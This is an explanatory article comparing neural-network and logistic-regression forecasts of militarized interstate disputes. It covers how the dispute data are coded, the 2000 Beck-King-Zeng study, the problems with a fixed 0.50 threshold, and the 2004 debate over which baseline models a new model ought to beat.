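# Neural-network forecasts of militarized interstate disputes: comparison with simpler models and the limits of ROC and AUC

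## What is being forecast, and the two kinds of model

A militarized interstate dispute, or MID, is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Since the 1990s political scientists have tried to forecast which pairs of countries will enter one. Some have used neural networks and others logistic regression, a much simpler model, and they disagree about whether the networks forecast any better. Part of that disagreement comes from the data, because MIDs cover a broader range of events than the word "conflict" suggests.

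### Disputes and how researchers code them

The standard list of disputes comes from the Correlates of War Project, an academic data-collection effort founded by the political scientist J. David Singer. Its *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers 1816 to 2014. The project's coders start from single incidents, such as a threat or a border clash, and join related incidents into disputes. According to Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019) in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, two incidents belong to the same dispute if they share participants, a location and at least one issue, and are no more than six months apart. Each incident must be a deliberate, overt act sanctioned by a government.

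Coders also grade hostility from 1 to 5. Level 1 means no militarized action, level 2 a threat of force, and level 3 a display of force, such as an alert or a mobilization. Level 4 is the use of force, including blockades, seizures, attacks and clashes. Level 5 is war. The project officially defines MIDs in terms of force "short of war", but the data include disputes that became wars, so every war counts as a MID. Wars make up a very small share of all MIDs.

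The grades are coarse, since a blockade and a clash both score 4. In *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014*, Gibler and Miller (2023) compare the Cuban Missile Crisis, which could have ended in global war but which they count as a confrontation without fatalities, with clashes between two forces over goats and mules that had strayed across a border. In their own dataset, a rival to the Correlates of War list, 1,303 of 1,881 confrontations had no fatalities and 102 reached the war level, according to the charts in their *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Data Set* (2023). So a model that correctly forecasts a dispute has usually forecast something well short of a war, and often something that few people outside the two countries noticed.

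The list also contains errors. Gibler, Miller and Little suggested removing 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total. For some of these they could find no militarized incident, and others duplicated disputes already on the list. Their corrected version circulates as the *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*.

Errors also arise when researchers convert a dispute with many participants into pairs of states. In the First Gulf War, the original file puts Jordan on Iraq's side at hostility level 1. A program that pairs everyone on one side with everyone on the other makes Jordan the initiator of a dispute with each member of the coalition, although Jordan took no militarized action against any of them. When Maoz and colleagues researched each pair by hand, their list agreed with one widely used machine-made list on only 68.7% of cases. About 85% of disputes avoid this problem because they have a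 single state on each side, and most of the errors are in the world wars and the Gulf War. Still, the errors affect any forecasting score, and two studies that appear to forecast the same disputes may be using somewhat different lists of pairs.

### Dyad-years, relevant pairs and onset

The usual unit of analysis is the dyad-year, which is one pair of countries in one year. The United States and Canada in 1920 are therefore a separate case from the same two countries in 1921. *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, a chapter of an online textbook, builds the full set of 918,315 dyad-years for 1816 to 2014. Its row for the United States and Canada in 1920 records that they are neighbours, that one is a major power, that their capitals are about 735 kilometres apart, and that no dispute began between them that year.

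Most of those 918,315 rows pair countries with neither the means nor a reason to fight each other. Researchers therefore often keep only the politically relevant dyads. *The Relevance of Politically Relevant Dyads* (Lemke and Reed, 2001) defines these as pairs of contiguous states or pairs that include at least one major power. The textbook chapter also counts countries as contiguous if less than 400 miles of water separates them. Lemke and Reed asked whether using this nonrandom sample threatens researchers' inferences. The filter discards many peaceful cases and a few real disputes. It also raises the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are disputes, so base rates from filtered and unfiltered data are not comparable.

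*Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* (Beck, King and Zeng 2000) is the central article in the debate over networks. It uses 23,529 dyad-years from politically relevant dyads between 1947 and 1989, leaving out pairs in which the major power had little interest in the region, such as China and the Latin American states. The outcome is dispute onset, coded 1 in the year a new dispute begins and 0 in a year of peace. The data exclude the later years of a continuing dispute, because including them would let a model gain accuracy simply by forecasting that a dispute already under way will continue.

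Onsets occurred in 976 of the 23,529 dyad-years, or 4.1%. They are rare even among pairs of states that could fight, because most of these pairs have no quarrel worth threatening force over, and those that do still go most years without a new dispute.

### The usual inputs

Beck and colleagues gave both of their models the same seven inputs. Two are yes-or-no variables for whether the two countries are contiguous and whether they are allied through a defence pact, a neutrality pact or a looser entente. A third stands in for shared preferences by measuring how similar the countries' alliances with all other states are, from −1 to 1. Relative power runs from 0, if the two are equally strong, to 1, if one holds all the military capability. Each country's democracy score is a separate input, from −10 for extreme autocracy to +10 for full democracy. The last input is the number of years since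 the pair's previous dispute.

That list omits trade, which many other studies include. Maoz and colleagues use the logarithm of total trade between the two countries. Lagazio and Russett's *A Neural Network Analysis of Militarized Disputes, 1885–1992* treats economic interdependence as one of the main restraints on fighting, along with democracy and shared membership of international organizations.

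Successive years of one pair are not independent cases, since a recent dispute may make another more likely, and the count of peaceful years lets a model allow for this. Lagazio and Russett object that a separate term for time assumes that time acts separately from the other inputs. Trade falls when a conflict breaks out and recovers as peace lasts, so the effects of trade and time are hard to separate. The objection applies most strongly to a model that simply adds up its inputs, as the standard one does.

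### The logit and what it holds fixed

That standard model is logistic regression, or logit. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant, and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve so that the answer lies between 0 and 1. With k inputs x₁ to xₖ, the probability p of a dispute is

p = Λ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ), where Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The letter Λ stands for the S-shaped curve, and the β's are the coefficients that the researcher estimates from the data.

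How much does p move when one input changes slightly? The slope of the curve Λ at any point equals its height times one minus its height, that is, p(1−p). By the chain rule, the effect of input number h is then

p(1−p) × βₕ.

Suppose the democracy score has a coefficient of −0.1, a number invented for illustration. For a pair with a 50% chance of a dispute, p(1−p) is 0.25, so the probability falls at a rate of 2.5 percentage points per point of democracy. At 4%, close to the average in the 2000 data, the rate is about 0.4 percentage points. At one in ten thousand, it is about 0.001 percentage points.

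So effects in a logit shrink as disputes become less likely. Beck and colleagues grant this but call the effects nearly constant in practice, because almost every probability the logit yields for conflict data falls in a narrow range just above zero. This slightly overstates the point, since effects are proportional to p(1−p), which grows about sixteenfold between a probability of 1% and one of 20%. The logit's more important restriction is that the same small change in an input must have the same effect on any two pairs with the same probability of a dispute, whatever put them at that probability. If contiguity matters three times as much as alliance for one pair, it does so for every pair. An input that lowers the risk for one pair must also lower it for every other pair.

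A researcher can loosen these restrictions by adding products of inputs. Multiplying democracy by contiguity, for instance, lets democracy matter more between neighbours. But the researcher has to choose the products in advance, and seven inputs allow 21 products of two inputs and 120 products of two or more. Many of these products are highly correlated, which makes the estimates unstable.

### The conjecture

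Quantitative findings on conflict kept changing from article to article, and most estimated effects were small. Beck and colleagues wanted a more flexible model because they conjectured that the causes of conflict have almost no effect for the great majority of pairs of countries and a large, stable effect for the few pairs already at high risk. For example, Swaziland and St. Lucia have practically no chance of going to war, so if one of them became slightly less democratic, the added risk would be too small to detect. If Iran and Iraq became slightly more democratic, the probability of war between them might drop sharply.

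A model that assumes similar effects everywhere would average many near-zero effects with a few large ones. The estimate would be small, and it would change a lot whenever a researcher added or dropped a few of the dangerous pairs. The article compares this to a survey on lifestyle and a rare disease. Healthy living may protect the people at risk very well, but the average effect over everyone will still look small because hardly anyone was going to fall ill.

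The conjecture fits the unstable findings in the literature, but bad data could also explain them, and the article names this as the leading alternative. The article's examples also concern war, while the outcome it models is any new dispute, even one that involves only a threat. The conjecture can be tested with forecasts. If effects differ this much between pairs of states, a model that lets them differ should forecast new cases better than a logit with the same inputs, and if the conjecture is wrong, the extra flexibility should not improve the forecasts.

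### The network

The neural network in the 2000 study is an extension of the logit. In place of one weighted sum and one S-shaped curve it has M of them, each with its own set of coefficients. A further weighted sum combines the M results, and a last S-shaped curve brings the total back between 0 and 1:

p = Λ(γ₀ + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + … + γₘsₘ),

where each s is itself a small logit of the original inputs,

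sⱼ = Λ(βⱼ₀ + βⱼ₁x₁ + … + βⱼₖxₖ).

The subscript m on the last term stands for M, the number of curves. Together the curves make up the "hidden layer". With enough of them, the formula can approximate practically any relationship between the inputs and the probability of a dispute, but it has M(k+2)+1 values to estimate. Beck and colleagues chose 25 curves, so with seven inputs their network has 226 adjustable numbers, where the logit has 8. To constrain such a flexible model, they started by assuming that each number is probably close to zero, which favours smooth surfaces unless the data strongly support a bend.

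Applying the chain rule twice gives the effect of input h in the network:

p(1−p) × [γ₁β₁ₕs₁(1−s₁) + … + γₘβₘₕsₘ(1−sₘ)].

The factor p(1−p) is the same as before, but the network has a bracketed quantity that depends on all the pair's inputs instead of the logit's single fixed coefficient.

An invented example with one hidden curve shows how much the effect of democracy can vary between pairs of countries in a neural network. The sum inside the curve is −6, plus 3 if the countries are neighbours, plus 3 if they fought recently, minus 0.3 for each point of democracy. The outer sum is −5 plus 5 times the curve. Two pairs both score 0 on democracy. For the first, distant countries with no recent dispute, the curve is almost flat, p is 0.7%, and p falls at a rate of about 0.0025 percentage points per point of democracy. For the second, neighbours that fought recently, the curve is at its steepest,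 p is 7.6%, and the rate is about 2.6 percentage points. The second effect is roughly a thousand times the first, whereas in a logit that gave the two pairs these same probabilities it would be only about ten times as large.

With several curves, the effect of an input can also change direction. The risk of a dispute may rise and then fall as one side grows stronger than the other, a pattern that some game-theoretic work on war predicts and that a plain logit cannot reproduce. But nobody can interpret the 226 numbers directly. To see how the model's forecast varies with democracy or alliances, a researcher has to plot the predicted probability against that input while holding the others fixed, and the plot depends on the values at which they are held.

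Philip Schrodt had already tried a neural network on interstate conflict data in 1991, but conflict was rare in the data, and a network trained mostly on cases of peace tends to forecast peace. According to Lagazio and Russett, Schrodt tried to correct this by repeating the conflict cases in the training set, the cases used to fit the model. This improved the network's fit to the training set but made it worse at classifying new cases. Langche Zeng's 1999 article *Prediction and Classification with Neural Network Models* explained the method to social scientists, and Zeng then co-wrote the 2000 study with two others.

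### Four outcomes of a forecast

Both models produce probabilities. To get a yes-or-no forecast, the researcher picks a threshold and forecasts a dispute wherever the probability exceeds it. Each dyad-year then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether a dispute was forecast and whether one occurred. The numbers below are invented for 1,000 dyad-years, with disputes about as common as in the 2000 data.

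| | Dispute began | Peace held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dispute forecast** | 20 (hits) | 40 (false alarms) | 60 |
| **Peace forecast** | 20 (misses) | 920 (correct forecasts of peace) | 940 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The hit rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of actual disputes that the model forecast, 20 of 40, or 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of peaceful dyad-years that the model wrongly flagged, 40 of 960, or 4.2%. Precision is the share of forecast disputes that happened, 20 of 60, so a warning from this model has a 33% chance of being correct.

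The false-alarm rate and precision both depend on the same 40 false alarms, but they can look very different because the false-alarm rate divides by the many peaceful cases and precision divides by the few alarms. Overall accuracy is less useful than either. The invented model is right in 940 of 1,000 cases, while a rule that always forecasts peace would be right in 960 and miss every dispute.

All these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. Lowering it moves cases from the second row of the table to the first, which can add hits but usually also adds false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off at every possible threshold. Beck and colleagues used the customary threshold of 0.50, but the probabilities from their logit did not reach that level for any pair in any year.

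## Reading a forecast table: the 2000 comparison of a network with logit

Beck and colleagues fitted a neural network and a logit to the years 1947 to 1985 and used both to forecast new disputes from 1986 to 1989. With the threshold at 0.50, the network forecast 16.7% of the disputes and the logit forecast none. The network correctly classified 99.42% of the peaceful cases and the logit 100%. According to the article, no legitimate statistical model of annual data had ever given an international conflict a probability above 0.50, correctly or not.

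The article won the Gosnell Prize, an award for work in political methodology, and its main result became a standard reference. Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, credit the article with starting the contemporary debate on predictive models of conflict. They report that the network predicted 17% of conflicts and logit 0%, but they leave out the false alarms, which make a large difference to how good the network looks.

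### Choosing and fitting the network

The split by date gave a training set of 21,047 dyad-years with 892 onsets and a test set of 2,482 dyad-years with 84 onsets. Beck and colleagues used the test years only once, after making all their other choices. They considered a split by date a tougher test than picking test cases at random from the whole period, and closer to real forecasting.

The researchers' main choice was how many S-shaped curves to put in the hidden layer. To choose without using the test years, they split the 1947–85 data at random into two equal halves, fitted networks to one half and compared their forecasts on the other. They tried nine sizes between 5 and 50 curves, looking for the smallest network that performed satisfactorily. Networks with around 25 curves did clearly better than those with around 20, and larger ones were not significantly better still. A second random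 split of the same years also supported using about 25.

The article defends the network's 226 parameters by pointing to the size of the data set, which has about 93 training cases per parameter. But most of those cases are peaceful, and peaceful cases provide less information. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain that in a logit the information a case adds about the coefficients grows with p(1−p), where p is the model's probability of the event. When events are rare, this quantity is usually larger for the cases in which the event happened, because the model gives them probabilities closer to one half. The training set has 111 onsets per parameter for the logit and about 4 for the network. With so few, the network could easily fit chance patterns in the training years.

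Beck and colleagues relied on their priors to prevent this. In effect, the fitting procedure looks for the parameters that make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] − ½ Σ αₕWₕ

Here yᵢ is 1 if dyad-year i had an onset and 0 if it did not, and pᵢ is the network's predicted probability of an onset. The first sum rises as the predicted probabilities get higher for disputes and lower for peaceful cases. The second sum penalizes large parameters. The parameters fall into nine groups: one for the constants inside the curves, one for each of the seven inputs, and one for the weights that combine the curves. Wₕ is the sum of the squared parameters in group h, and αₕ sets the strength of the penalty on that group.

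Small coefficients keep each S-shaped curve close to its nearly straight middle, so the penalty favours smooth surfaces. The procedure also estimates the α's from the data. If an input contributes little, its α grows and all 25 of its coefficients shrink towards zero together. The network is therefore less flexible than one with 226 unconstrained parameters, though only a test on new data can show whether the penalty was strong enough.

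### From percentages to counts

The article's forecast table gives the number of disputes and peaceful dyad-years in each year, and the percentage of each that the models forecast correctly. Multiplying the number of cases by the percentage gives the number of correct forecasts. In 1986, for example, 18.5% of 27 disputes is 5 hits, and 99.83% of 584 peaceful cases is 583, which leaves 1 false alarm. For the training years, the rounded percentage fits either 84 or 85 false alarms, but only 84 also agrees with the article's figure for the whole period.

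| Years | Disputes | Network's hits | Peaceful dyad-years | Network's false alarms | Network's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 27 | 5 | 584 | 1 | 83% |
| 1987 | 28 | 4 | 587 | 6 | 40% |
| 1988 | 13 | 3 | 609 | 4 | 43% |
| 1989 | 16 | 2 | 618 | 3 | 40% |
| **1986–89 (test)** | 84 | 14 | 2,398 | 14 | 50% |
| **1947–85 (training)** | 892 | 226 | 20,155 | 84 | 73% |

The logit had no hits and no false alarms in any year.

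In the four test years, the network gave 28 warnings, of which 14 were correct and 14 were false alarms. It missed another 70 disputes. The false alarms are hard to notice in the original table because they appear as the difference between 99.42% and 100% of a very large number of peaceful cases.

The two models tied on overall accuracy, each classifying 2,398 of 2,482 cases correctly. The network got 14 disputes and 2,384 peaceful cases right, while the logit got no disputes and 2,398 peaceful cases right. Compared with always forecasting peace, each hit adds one correct forecast and each false alarm takes one away, so the network's 14 hits and 14 false alarms cancel out. In the training years the network came out ahead by 226 − 84 = 142 cases, but that lead disappeared on new data.

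Overall accuracy, on which the network tied with a model that never forecasts a dispute, is a poor measure when disputes are so rare. Onsets made up 3.4% of the test cases, so 28 dyad-years drawn at random would have included about one dispute. The 28 that the network flagged included 14, far more than chance could explain. Anyone who thinks missing a dispute is worse than raising a false alarm should prefer the network to a model that gives no warnings.

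Still, the network did worse on new data than on its training data. Its hit rate fell from 25.3% to 16.7%, which Beck and colleagues attribute to either slight overfitting or changes in the world after 1985. They do not discuss precision, which fell from 73% to 50%. Disputes were a little rarer in the test years, which alone would have lowered precision to about 68%. The rest of the fall came from the lower hit rate and a higher false-alarm rate. The network had given each of the 28 pairs a probability above 0.50, so if those probabilities were accurate, more than 14 of the pairs would be expected to have disputes.

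The figure of 16.7% rests on 14 hits out of 84 disputes. The Wilson formula, which suits small counts, gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 26%, which just includes the training figure of 25.3%. Beck and colleagues report that the drop from the training years lies just outside the 95% confidence interval, and the simplest textbook formula leads to the same conclusion, with an interval of about 9% to 25%. The hit rate alone is therefore borderline evidence of a real decline. Both formulas also assume that the 84 disputes are independent. Some probably are not, because one crisis can set off disputes between several pairs of countries, and the true uncertainty is then larger.

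Beck and colleagues treat the yearly results as further support. The hit rate stayed between 12.5% (2 of 16 disputes) and 23.1% (3 of 13) in all four years, which they call a reasonably narrow range and a sign of durable structure. But one more hit in 1989 would have raised that year's rate from 12.5% to 18.8%. With so few disputes each year, the yearly rates would usually differ by more than this even if the network's true hit rate never changed, so their closeness is partly luck and adds little evidence beyond the total.

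### What the logit's zero means

We cannot tell from the logit's hit rate of 0% whether it gave disputes higher probabilities than peaceful cases. At this threshold, pairs with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.001 both count as forecasts of peace.

King and Zeng point out that in most applications to rare events, every case gets a low probability, including those in which the event happened, but a model with some explanatory power will usually give those cases higher probabilities than the rest. They also show that logit tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, sometimes by a meaningful amount even with thousands of cases. That bias shrinks as the number of events grows. With 892 onsets and only eight coefficients, it is probably too small to explain why the logit probabilities never reached 0.50.

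*Regression and Other Stories* (Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, 2020) gives an example in which a fixed threshold hides a large difference between two models. A disease affects 1% of a population. One model gives everybody a probability of 0.01. The other uses age, sex and symptoms to identify a small group with a probability of 0.40, and gives nearly everyone else a very low one. The second model is far more useful, but at a threshold of 0.50 both predict that nobody is ill, so both have an error rate of 1%.

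Suppose that 100 people in 10,000 have the disease, and 90 of them belong to the high-risk group of 225. If we lower the threshold to 0.30, the second model identifies those 90 patients but also gives 135 false alarms. The first model still identifies none of the patients. It gives everyone the same probability, so any threshold flags either the whole population or no one.

Real forecasts can change just as much. For example, in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) used a widely cited model of civil war onset to forecast the years 2000 to 2009, during which there were 33 onsets. They let each country's probability build up for as long as no war began.

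| Threshold | Onsets forecast | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 26 |
| 0.10 | 15 | 256 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 508 |

Every row shows the same model at a different threshold, so reading one row alone can be misleading. In the first row, the model misses almost every war but raises no false alarms. At the lowest threshold, it forecasts nearly two-thirds of the onsets, but 96% of its warnings are wrong.

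The 2000 comparison of 16.7% with 0% therefore reflects both how well each model ranks pairs of countries by risk and how high its probabilities are. We can separate these by allowing both models the same number of warnings. The network gave 28, so we would take the 28 test cases with the highest logit probabilities and count the disputes among them. If 14 of those were disputes, the logit would have matched the network at that number of warnings, despite its score of zero in the published table.

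The article gives no such count, but Beck and colleagues address the objection in a footnote. They accept that a different threshold would make sense if missing a war were more or less harmful than wrongly forecasting one. They keep 0.50 because nearly all the literature uses it, and because changing it would turn some forecasts of peace into forecasts of conflict without altering the models. They also claim that no threshold would bring the logit's performance close to the network's.

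As evidence they cite a plot of predicted probabilities against observed frequencies, which gives the claim some support. In the test years the logit's probabilities were roughly accurate and none was above 0.50, so we should expect its top 28 cases to include fewer than 14 disputes. But the plot does not show how many cases lie in each range of probability, so we cannot tell whether the logit would have found 13 disputes or 5. It also does not show what would happen with 200 or 500 warnings. A forecaster who wanted to catch most of the 70 disputes that the network missed would have to go that far down the list, to cases with low probabilities. According to the article, the two models track each other very well in that range.

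The claim is therefore plausible for the few most dangerous pairs and untested for the rest. Researchers can check it because Beck and colleagues deposited their data and programs in a public archive, which distributes the files as received. *Untangling Neural Nets* (de Marchi, Gelpi and Grynaviski 2004) objected to both the logit and the standards for judging forecasts, and *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict* (Beck, King and Zeng 2004) defended the network.

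### What the plots of marginal effects show

Beck and colleagues used the forecasts mainly to test their conjecture that the causes of conflict have large effects only where the risk is already high. To look at the effects themselves, they plotted each model's predicted probability of a dispute against one input at a time, in a high-risk and a low-risk version. They set the other inputs to their medians among dyad-years with a dispute for the high-risk version, and among peaceful dyad-years for the low-risk version.

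The models differ most clearly in the effect of the years since the last dispute. For a high-risk pair that had a dispute the year before, the probability of another is below 0.25 in the logit and almost 0.80 in the network. The network's probability then falls to nearly zero over about a decade of peace. Many of its 28 warnings were therefore probably about pairs that had clashed recently. Contiguity matters in both models, but for a high-risk pair its effect is more than twice as large in the network as in the logit.

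Power asymmetry has almost no effect in the logit. In the network's high-risk plots, the probability of a dispute rises and then falls as one side becomes stronger relative to the other. The similarity of the two countries' alliances also has a strong effect that changes direction. A large change in either input can move the probability by more than 50 percentage points. If the true probability rises and then falls with power asymmetry, the logit's single slope averages the two parts and may be close to zero. Beck and colleagues count the network's agreement with game-theoretic predictions in its favour.

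Because each country has its own democracy score, Beck and colleagues plotted the effect of democracy on contour maps with one country's score on each axis. In the network's map, democracy makes no difference for low-risk pairs but can change the probability of a dispute by about 40 percentage points for high-risk pairs, far more than in the logit. Risk is lowest when both countries are highly democratic, highest when both have middling scores, and in between when at least one is an extreme autocracy. Beck and colleagues conclude that scholars are right to believe democracies rarely fight each other, but that they underestimate the effect for high-risk pairs, where it matters, and overestimate it for the rest.

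The plots match what the conjecture predicts, but they are weaker evidence than the forecasts because they describe the network's fit to the training years. The test on 1986 to 1989 checked the network's predictions as a whole, not the shape of any one curve. If recent disputes and contiguity account for most of the 14 hits, the network could have forecast just as well with a mistaken curve for democracy.

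The use of medians is another weakness. Each median is calculated separately, so together they may describe a pair of countries that never existed. A different high-risk profile could also give different curves. The article acknowledges that the democracy map's estimates are least certain where the network predicts the most disputes, because few pairs in the postwar data had two middling democracy scores. The map has no error bars, although the plots for the other inputs do.

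Beck and colleagues also treat successful forecasts as support for a causal reading. They argue that a causal theory of conflict should produce accurate forecasts if it describes a stable feature of the world, and that a supposed cause is of doubtful value if it doesn't help with forecasting. This is a reasonable way to rule theories out but a less convincing way to confirm them, because an input can forecast disputes reliably without causing them. A recent dispute may predict another mainly because the two countries still have the same unresolved quarrel. In that case, the steep curve for peace years would help a forecaster but would not show that one dispute causes the next.

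## Choosing the simpler model: the 2004 dispute over the baseline

A new model can look good because it is compared with a weak one. The 2000 study compared its neural network with one particular logit, a weighted sum of seven inputs with no squared terms or products, which predicted no disputes. In 2004 the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the study, printed a critique by Scott de Marchi, Christopher Gelpi and Jeffrey Grynaviski, followed by a reply from Beck, King and Zeng. Both sides used the same data and agreed that forecasts of new cases should be one of the main tests of a conflict model, but they disagreed about whether the network forecast better than simpler models.

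### The critics' case

In *Untangling Neural Nets*, de Marchi and colleagues objected to the content of the logit in the 2000 study and to the standards for assessing the forecasts. They also raised concerns about what a model as flexible as a neural network means for building theories. They estimated a logit they considered more complete and compared it with a neural network and a linear discriminant analysis. They concluded that the network did not perform substantially better than either.

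Linear discriminant analysis assumes that the inputs for disputes and for peaceful dyad-years follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread but different centres. It finds the weighted sum of the inputs that best separates the two groups, and forecasts a dispute when that sum is high enough.

Under those assumptions the probability of a dispute follows the same formula as in a logit:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ.

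The logit and discriminant analysis differ only in how they estimate the β's, and discriminant analysis assumes normally distributed inputs. Conflict data violate that assumption, since a yes-or-no input such as contiguity cannot be normally distributed. The second comparison therefore adds less than it seems to, because it tests the network against a close relative of the logit. Still, if such a rigid method does perform about as well as the network, the network's flexibility helps little on these data.

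The critics argue that networks have "few unambiguous advantages" and significant drawbacks, so if the forecasts are about equally good, researchers should prefer the models that make it easier to test hypotheses. Beck and colleagues attribute a stronger claim to them, that properly specified logits outperform networks. That claim is harder to defend than the one in the critics' abstract, and disproving it would not be enough to answer them, because their argument requires only that logits forecast about as well as networks.

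Hypotheses are harder to test with the neural network than with a logit. In a logit, a researcher who wants to know whether alliances matter looks at one coefficient and its standard error. In the 2000 network, alliances have 25 coefficients, one in each S-shaped curve, and none can be interpreted alone. Beck and colleagues note that swapping two curves, together with their outer weights, leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so there is no fixed "seventh curve" whose coefficient could be tested. They offer plots with error bars instead, and treat the forecasts as the main test of the theory.

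But the logit's easy hypothesis tests are an advantage only if its formula has roughly the right shape, and the two sides disagreed about that shape. If an effect changes direction, as the network's results suggested for power asymmetry, a test of the logit's single slope may not detect it.

### The reply

Beck, King and Zeng began by arguing that the critics' results supported their own conjecture that the causes of conflict have large effects only where the risk is already high. This is reasonable, because a logit with enough added terms also lets effects differ from one pair of countries to another, so it too should forecast well if the conjecture is true. If a fuller logit and a network forecast equally well, that would count against the view that researchers need a network to find the pattern, but not against the conjecture.

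On the empirical question, they mainly answered that the network performs better once the same criterion is applied to both models. Using different criteria can easily mislead. Suppose a network at a threshold of 0.50 gives 14 hits and 14 false alarms, and a logit at a threshold of 0.10 gives 35 hits and 200 false alarms (the logit's numbers are invented). The logit has the better hit rate and the network the better precision, but we can't tell from either figure which model ranks the pairs of countries better. A fair comparison requires a shared criterion, but that isn't enough, as the shared threshold of 0.50 in the 2000 study shows.

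Beck and colleagues also report that switching from the logit to a network improved the forecasts by as much as adding the theoretical variables had. This comparison doesn't give the absolute size of either improvement. It would be true if the model without theoretical variables ranked a random dispute above a random peaceful case 80% of the time, the logit 82% and the network 84%, but also if the three figures were 60%, 75% and 90%.

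Which of these is closer depends on what the weakest model contains. In the 2000 logit, only contiguity and the number of peaceful years had a notable effect on the probability of a dispute, even for high-risk pairs. Democracy had a statistically significant but small effect, and the estimates for alliances, similarity and power asymmetry were very small and at best marginally significant. If the weakest model, which has no theoretical variables, still included contiguity and peace years, the logit probably improved on it only slightly, and the network's equal gain over the logit was also small. If it left them out, both gains could have been large. Even small gains would be somewhat embarrassing for the field, since they would mean that changing the formula had improved the forecasts as much as the theories behind the other variables had.

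### Democracy, and what a logit can borrow

The reply's most specific charge is that the critics' logit assumed the effect of democracy on war instead of estimating it. Some version of this charge applies to any logit. If the two countries' democracy scores are a and b, a plain logit adds β₁a + β₂b to its weighted sum. One more point of democracy in the first country then shifts the log-odds of a dispute by the same amount whether the second is a democracy or a dictatorship. Adding the product ab lets the shift depend on the second country's score, but only linearly. Researchers who merge the two scores into a single index also assume a particular way of combining them.

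The network's map of democracy, with its peak of risk where both countries have middling scores, had a more complicated shape. A logit can reproduce this, but the researcher must know which terms to add. Suppose the weighted sum is

z = c − 0.05(a + b) − 0.01(a² + b²),

where c stands for everything else about the pair, and all the numbers are invented. The formula gives these probabilities of a dispute:

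| Democracy scores | High-risk pair (c = 0) | Low-risk pair (c = −7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 50% | 0.09% |
| Both −10 | 27% | 0.03% |
| One −10, one +10 | 12% | 0.01% |
| Both +10 | 5% | 0.005% |

Democracy changes the probability by 45 percentage points for the high-risk pair, close to the 40 or so in the network's map, and by almost nothing for the low-risk pair. A logit with two squared terms and no interaction terms can therefore reproduce the pattern that Beck and colleagues present as a discovery of the network. In 2000 they granted that a researcher can "trick" a logit into producing such curves, but objected that the choice of curves is arbitrary.

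A forecaster could get the idea for those squared terms from the network's map. If a logit with those terms forecasts as well as the network, the forecaster should use the logit, which is easier to fit and explain. That result would support the critics' view of which model to use, but it would also support Beck and colleagues' use of a network to explore the data, since the network found the pattern.

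Borrowing a shape from the network's plots is legitimate, because those plots describe only the training years. The test years were a fresh test in 2000, but by 2004 their results had been in print for four years, so anyone on either side who revised a model could know how earlier ones had done. The textbook chapter *Dyadic Models of Conflict* warns that this kind of research leaves a lot of "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning many defensible choices of theory and measure. A researcher who tries ten fuller logits on the test years and reports the best one has in effect used a more flexible model than its coefficients suggest.

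### Why a more general model need not forecast better

Beck and colleagues call the logit "merely a limiting special case" of the network. They use this to explain why a network can pick up relationships that a logit rules out, and the argument is correct for that purpose.

The algebra needs only one hidden curve. An S-shaped curve is almost straight near zero, as lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon explain, so for small u, Λ(u) is approximately ½ + u/4. Let z be the logit's weighted sum and ε a small positive number. Multiplying z by ε keeps it in the straight part of the hidden curve. The outer sum can then undo the shrinkage with a constant of −2/ε and a weight of 4/ε:

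−2/ε + (4/ε) Λ(εz) ≈ z.

The final S-shaped curve turns this into approximately Λ(z), the logit's probability. With ε = 0.1 and z = −3, the network gives 4.8% and the logit 4.7%. The gap vanishes as ε approaches zero, but the outer weight grows without limit.

This also explains a footnote in the 2000 article, which states that the simple logit is not formally nested within the networks. A sum of S-shaped curves levels off at both ends, whereas the logit's weighted sum keeps rising or falling, so no finite set of weights makes the two identical. The logit is a limiting case of the networks rather than one of them, so the usual significance test for nested models does not apply. Beck and colleagues argued that the network's forecasts were so much better that any method for choosing between non-nested models would favor the network.

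The limiting case guarantees that a network with no penalty on large weights can fit the training data at least as well as a logit with the same inputs, or come arbitrarily close to doing so. This guarantee is weaker for the 2000 network, because its penalty discourages the large outer weights that the network may need to approximate the logit. It is weaker still if the logit includes variables that the network lacks.

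A network that fits the training years better than a logit will not necessarily forecast new data better. Because it is flexible, it can follow accidental bends in the risk of conflict as well as real ones. If the true relationship is close to a plain weighted sum, the logit's rigid formula keeps it from fitting those accidents, and it can forecast better than the network despite fitting the training years worse. Teaching material from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, includes an example built to favour a network, which beats logistic regression by more than thirty points. Two hidden curves are enough to divide the cases properly. Further curves add parameters and a little overfitting, and the wide networks change a lot when the training set changes, while the linear model changes very little. In a second example, detecting spam from the words in a message, replacing the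 linear model with a network brings almost no gain.

In their reply, Beck and colleagues write that researchers in fields where both methods are common would find the critics' preference for logit stunning. But neural networks' success in those fields doesn't show that they are better for conflict data, where the inputs are few and coarse and fewer than a thousand disputes are available for training.

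### A ladder of baselines

Much of the exchange concerned which logit model the neural network should have to outperform. Several logits could serve as the baseline, as could simpler rules, and outperforming each one shows something different about a new model.

| Baseline | What it uses | What beating it on new data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Always peace | No inputs | On accuracy, the new model's hits outnumber its false alarms |
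| Base rate | The share of disputes in the training years | The model can tell riskier pairs from safer ones |
| Contiguity and peace years | Two inputs | Something besides location and recent history helps |
| Standard logit | All seven inputs in a weighted sum | The plain weighted sum misses curves or interactions |
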